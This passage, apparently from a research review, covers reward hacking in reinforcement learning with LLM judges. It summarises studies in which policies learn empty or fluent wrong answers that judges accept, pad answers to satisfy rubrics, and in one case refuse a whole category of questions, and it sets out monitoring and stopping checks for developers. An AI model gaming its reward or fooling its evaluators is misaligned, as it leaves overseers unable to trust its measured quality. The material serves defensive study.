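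Twelve pairs of policy and judge are too few to tell whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the policy matters more. The fooled fraction's correlation with the lead was −0.30, and the interval for the difference between that correlation and the one with the judge's ability reaches zero. Some pairs also share a policy or a judge, so they provide less evidence than twelve independent pairs would. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family, so the study provides little evidence about supervising a policy stronger than the judge. All the judges answered without reasoning, and the training had no penalty for drift.

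Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern when Qwen 3 models trained on their own verdicts, with their reasoning suppressed. The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at 0.20. Using stronger judges or prompting the judge to redo the calculation didn't close the gap. Having the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate closed it, but this probably works only on problems the judge can solve.

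### Which mistake the policy finds first

Even when they see a reference answer, some judges accept responses that make no attempt at the problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether a developer can predict which kind of empty response a policy will exploit first.

GRPO can reinforce an answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure:

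exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

This is the number of rewards the pattern can expect in each early training step. Suppose a run uses 256 answers per step and the policy sometimes produces three patterns:

| Pattern (invented) | How often the policy writes it | How often the judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
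| A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| C | 4% | 10% | 1.0 |

A has the highest exposure, although B would rank first if we tested only the judge, and C would rank first if we looked only at the policy's answers.

The researchers planted the patterns because their original 1.5B policy hardly ever produced them: only 19 of its 174,760 answers contained one. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter of them with 14 kinds of empty answer, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. They varied how often each kind appeared from run to run, which changed how often the policy wrote a pattern while the judge stayed the same.

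A pattern counted as exploited when the share of all test answers that contained it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In 5 of the runs, as in the invented example, it was neither the most frequent pattern nor the one with the highest false-positive rate.

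In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs. It also roughly predicted when, because exploitation began after a few hundred rewarded answers, so doubling the exposure cut the wait by about half. Exploitation in these six runs began somewhat earlier than predicted, however. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92, but that figure applies only to this set-up.

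Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. One reason is that GRPO gives rarer rewards a larger advantage. On hard prompts, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers, so an accepted answer had an advantage of almost 1.9. On easy prompts, they accepted about 65%, and the advantage was about 0.7. The second reason is that a pattern has a positive advantage on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Pattern A was accepted 60% of the time, which is much more often than honest attempts on hard prompts (a fifth) but slightly less often than those on easy prompts (65%).

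A second pattern can later replace the first for the same reason. Once pattern A fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate is close to 60%, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still gain. Pattern B could then take over if the policy still writes it occasionally. Lyu and colleagues saw such takeovers in several runs, so exposure before training predicts only the first exploit.

Overall accuracy did not show which judges were safe from exploitation. A 1.5B judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.933, and a version fine-tuned for checking answers had 0.979. But on hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. A 35B judge from 2026 rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted one on 84.7% of problems.

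The study used one small policy and a list of known patterns. Because it planted those patterns, it doesn't show how often they arise naturally. Its main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. A list of empty answers would have missed the fluent wrong solutions that fooled the GSM8K judges, so a developer also has to check ordinary wrong answers.

### Exploiting a rubric

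A rubric divides the judgment into smaller questions, but the judge can still answer any of them wrongly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in the reward to observe hacking under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen 3 4B on instruction-following and health tasks. A 27B judge scored each answer against a rubric, and the answer got a bonus of 0.5 if it had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Each run used one of four such features.

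In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones early in training. The last two columns give scores on a separate benchmark for each task.

| Feature with a bonus | Task | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Score with the bonus | Score without it |
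|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Particular format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The policy generally found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it, because the rubric score then reinforced it too. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, so hacking can still emerge after 400 clean steps. The other two combinations showed no hacking, possibly because the policy rarely produced those features on those tasks. The results come from one 4B policy, and the "clean" score came from an LLM judge with its own biases.

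Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges' naturally occurring mistakes, rather than planted ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o mini or OpenAI's 120B open model as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

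With GPT-4o mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria, according to the panel's majority vote. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast illustrates how a policy's apparent improvements can be concentrated in criteria that the judge credits by mistake. With the 120B judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

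The judges credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, only implied the required point, or was on the right topic but made a different claim, and these three kinds of mistake were about equally common. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should therefore help with both strong and weak judges.

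A more accurate judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical policy with the one trained by the 120B judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

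The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A policy can satisfy such a rubric by adding material. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a reward that counted supported claims rose when the policy added true but irrelevant ones. Adding material, like copying under a reward for supported sentences, exploits the reward without any mistake by the judge. The remedy is to change the reward, for example by penalizing errors and irrelevance more heavily.

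### Checks before and during a run

Before training, a developer can sample the policy's answers, run the judge on them and examine the wrong answers it accepts. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for each starting policy and set of prompts, equal to about 5% of the number of answers in one of their training runs. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its true rate is probably below 0.075%. Hard prompts need a separate test. If the judge accepts more wrong answers than right ones on those prompts, as the Qwen 1.5B judge did at first, the developer should change the judge, add a reference answer or leave the prompts out.

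A second judge can give an early warning of hacking during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers every 20 steps with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The sign of hacking is a growing gap between their scores, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. If the training judge uses a rubric, the second judge should also grade some answers without it, because Mahmoud and colleagues found the loss of quality only that way.

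However, a held-out judge can miss the same mistakes. In Zhou's experiments, an answer passed only if judges from three model families all approved it, yet 55% of the errors that the policy had learned still passed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found less overlap. Wrong answers that fooled the Qwen 3B and 7B judges fooled a Llama 3B judge only 7% to 36% of the time. The overlap evidently varies, so some answers need to be labeled by people or checked against an answer key.

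When human labels are limited, most should go to answers that the training judge accepts, because exploitation appears there. Suppose people label 100 accepted answers at each check, and the share that is wrong rises from 20% to 40%. The increase is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The questions should be excluded from the policy's training, and the policy should answer them with the sampling settings that users will get.

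Grading against an answer key also needs checking. Some GSM8K policies stopped using the required answer format, so a strict checker marked their correct answers wrong. A more lenient checker still misread 17 of 300 answers.

Evaluators should also break results down by type of question and have people label some rejected answers and refusals. Otherwise an average can hide a loss like the one Yue and Vance found, where a policy learned from its judge to refuse a whole category of questions. Reading answers from early and late in training side by side also helps. Wang and colleagues tested automatic monitors on their six hacked runs without showing them the rubric score. The best monitor, an agent that compared answers from different stages of training, located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the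 six runs.

The developer should stop training when the reward keeps rising but the gold labels show the answers getting worse at two checks in a row. The developer should then return to the checkpoint whose answers got the best labels and measure it with a fresh set of labels. The reward alone does not reveal the decline. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy scored highest on an outside health benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training judge's score was still rising.

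Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the program measures how much less probable the same answers become when the rubric is hidden. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. However, each setting had only one run. The signal also can't detect faults in the rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric.

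Blocking the exploit and restarting training may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited, the policy exploited another, starting only 10 to 20 steps later than it had without the block. The audit therefore has to be repeated with the block in place, on samples from the checkpoint where training will resume.
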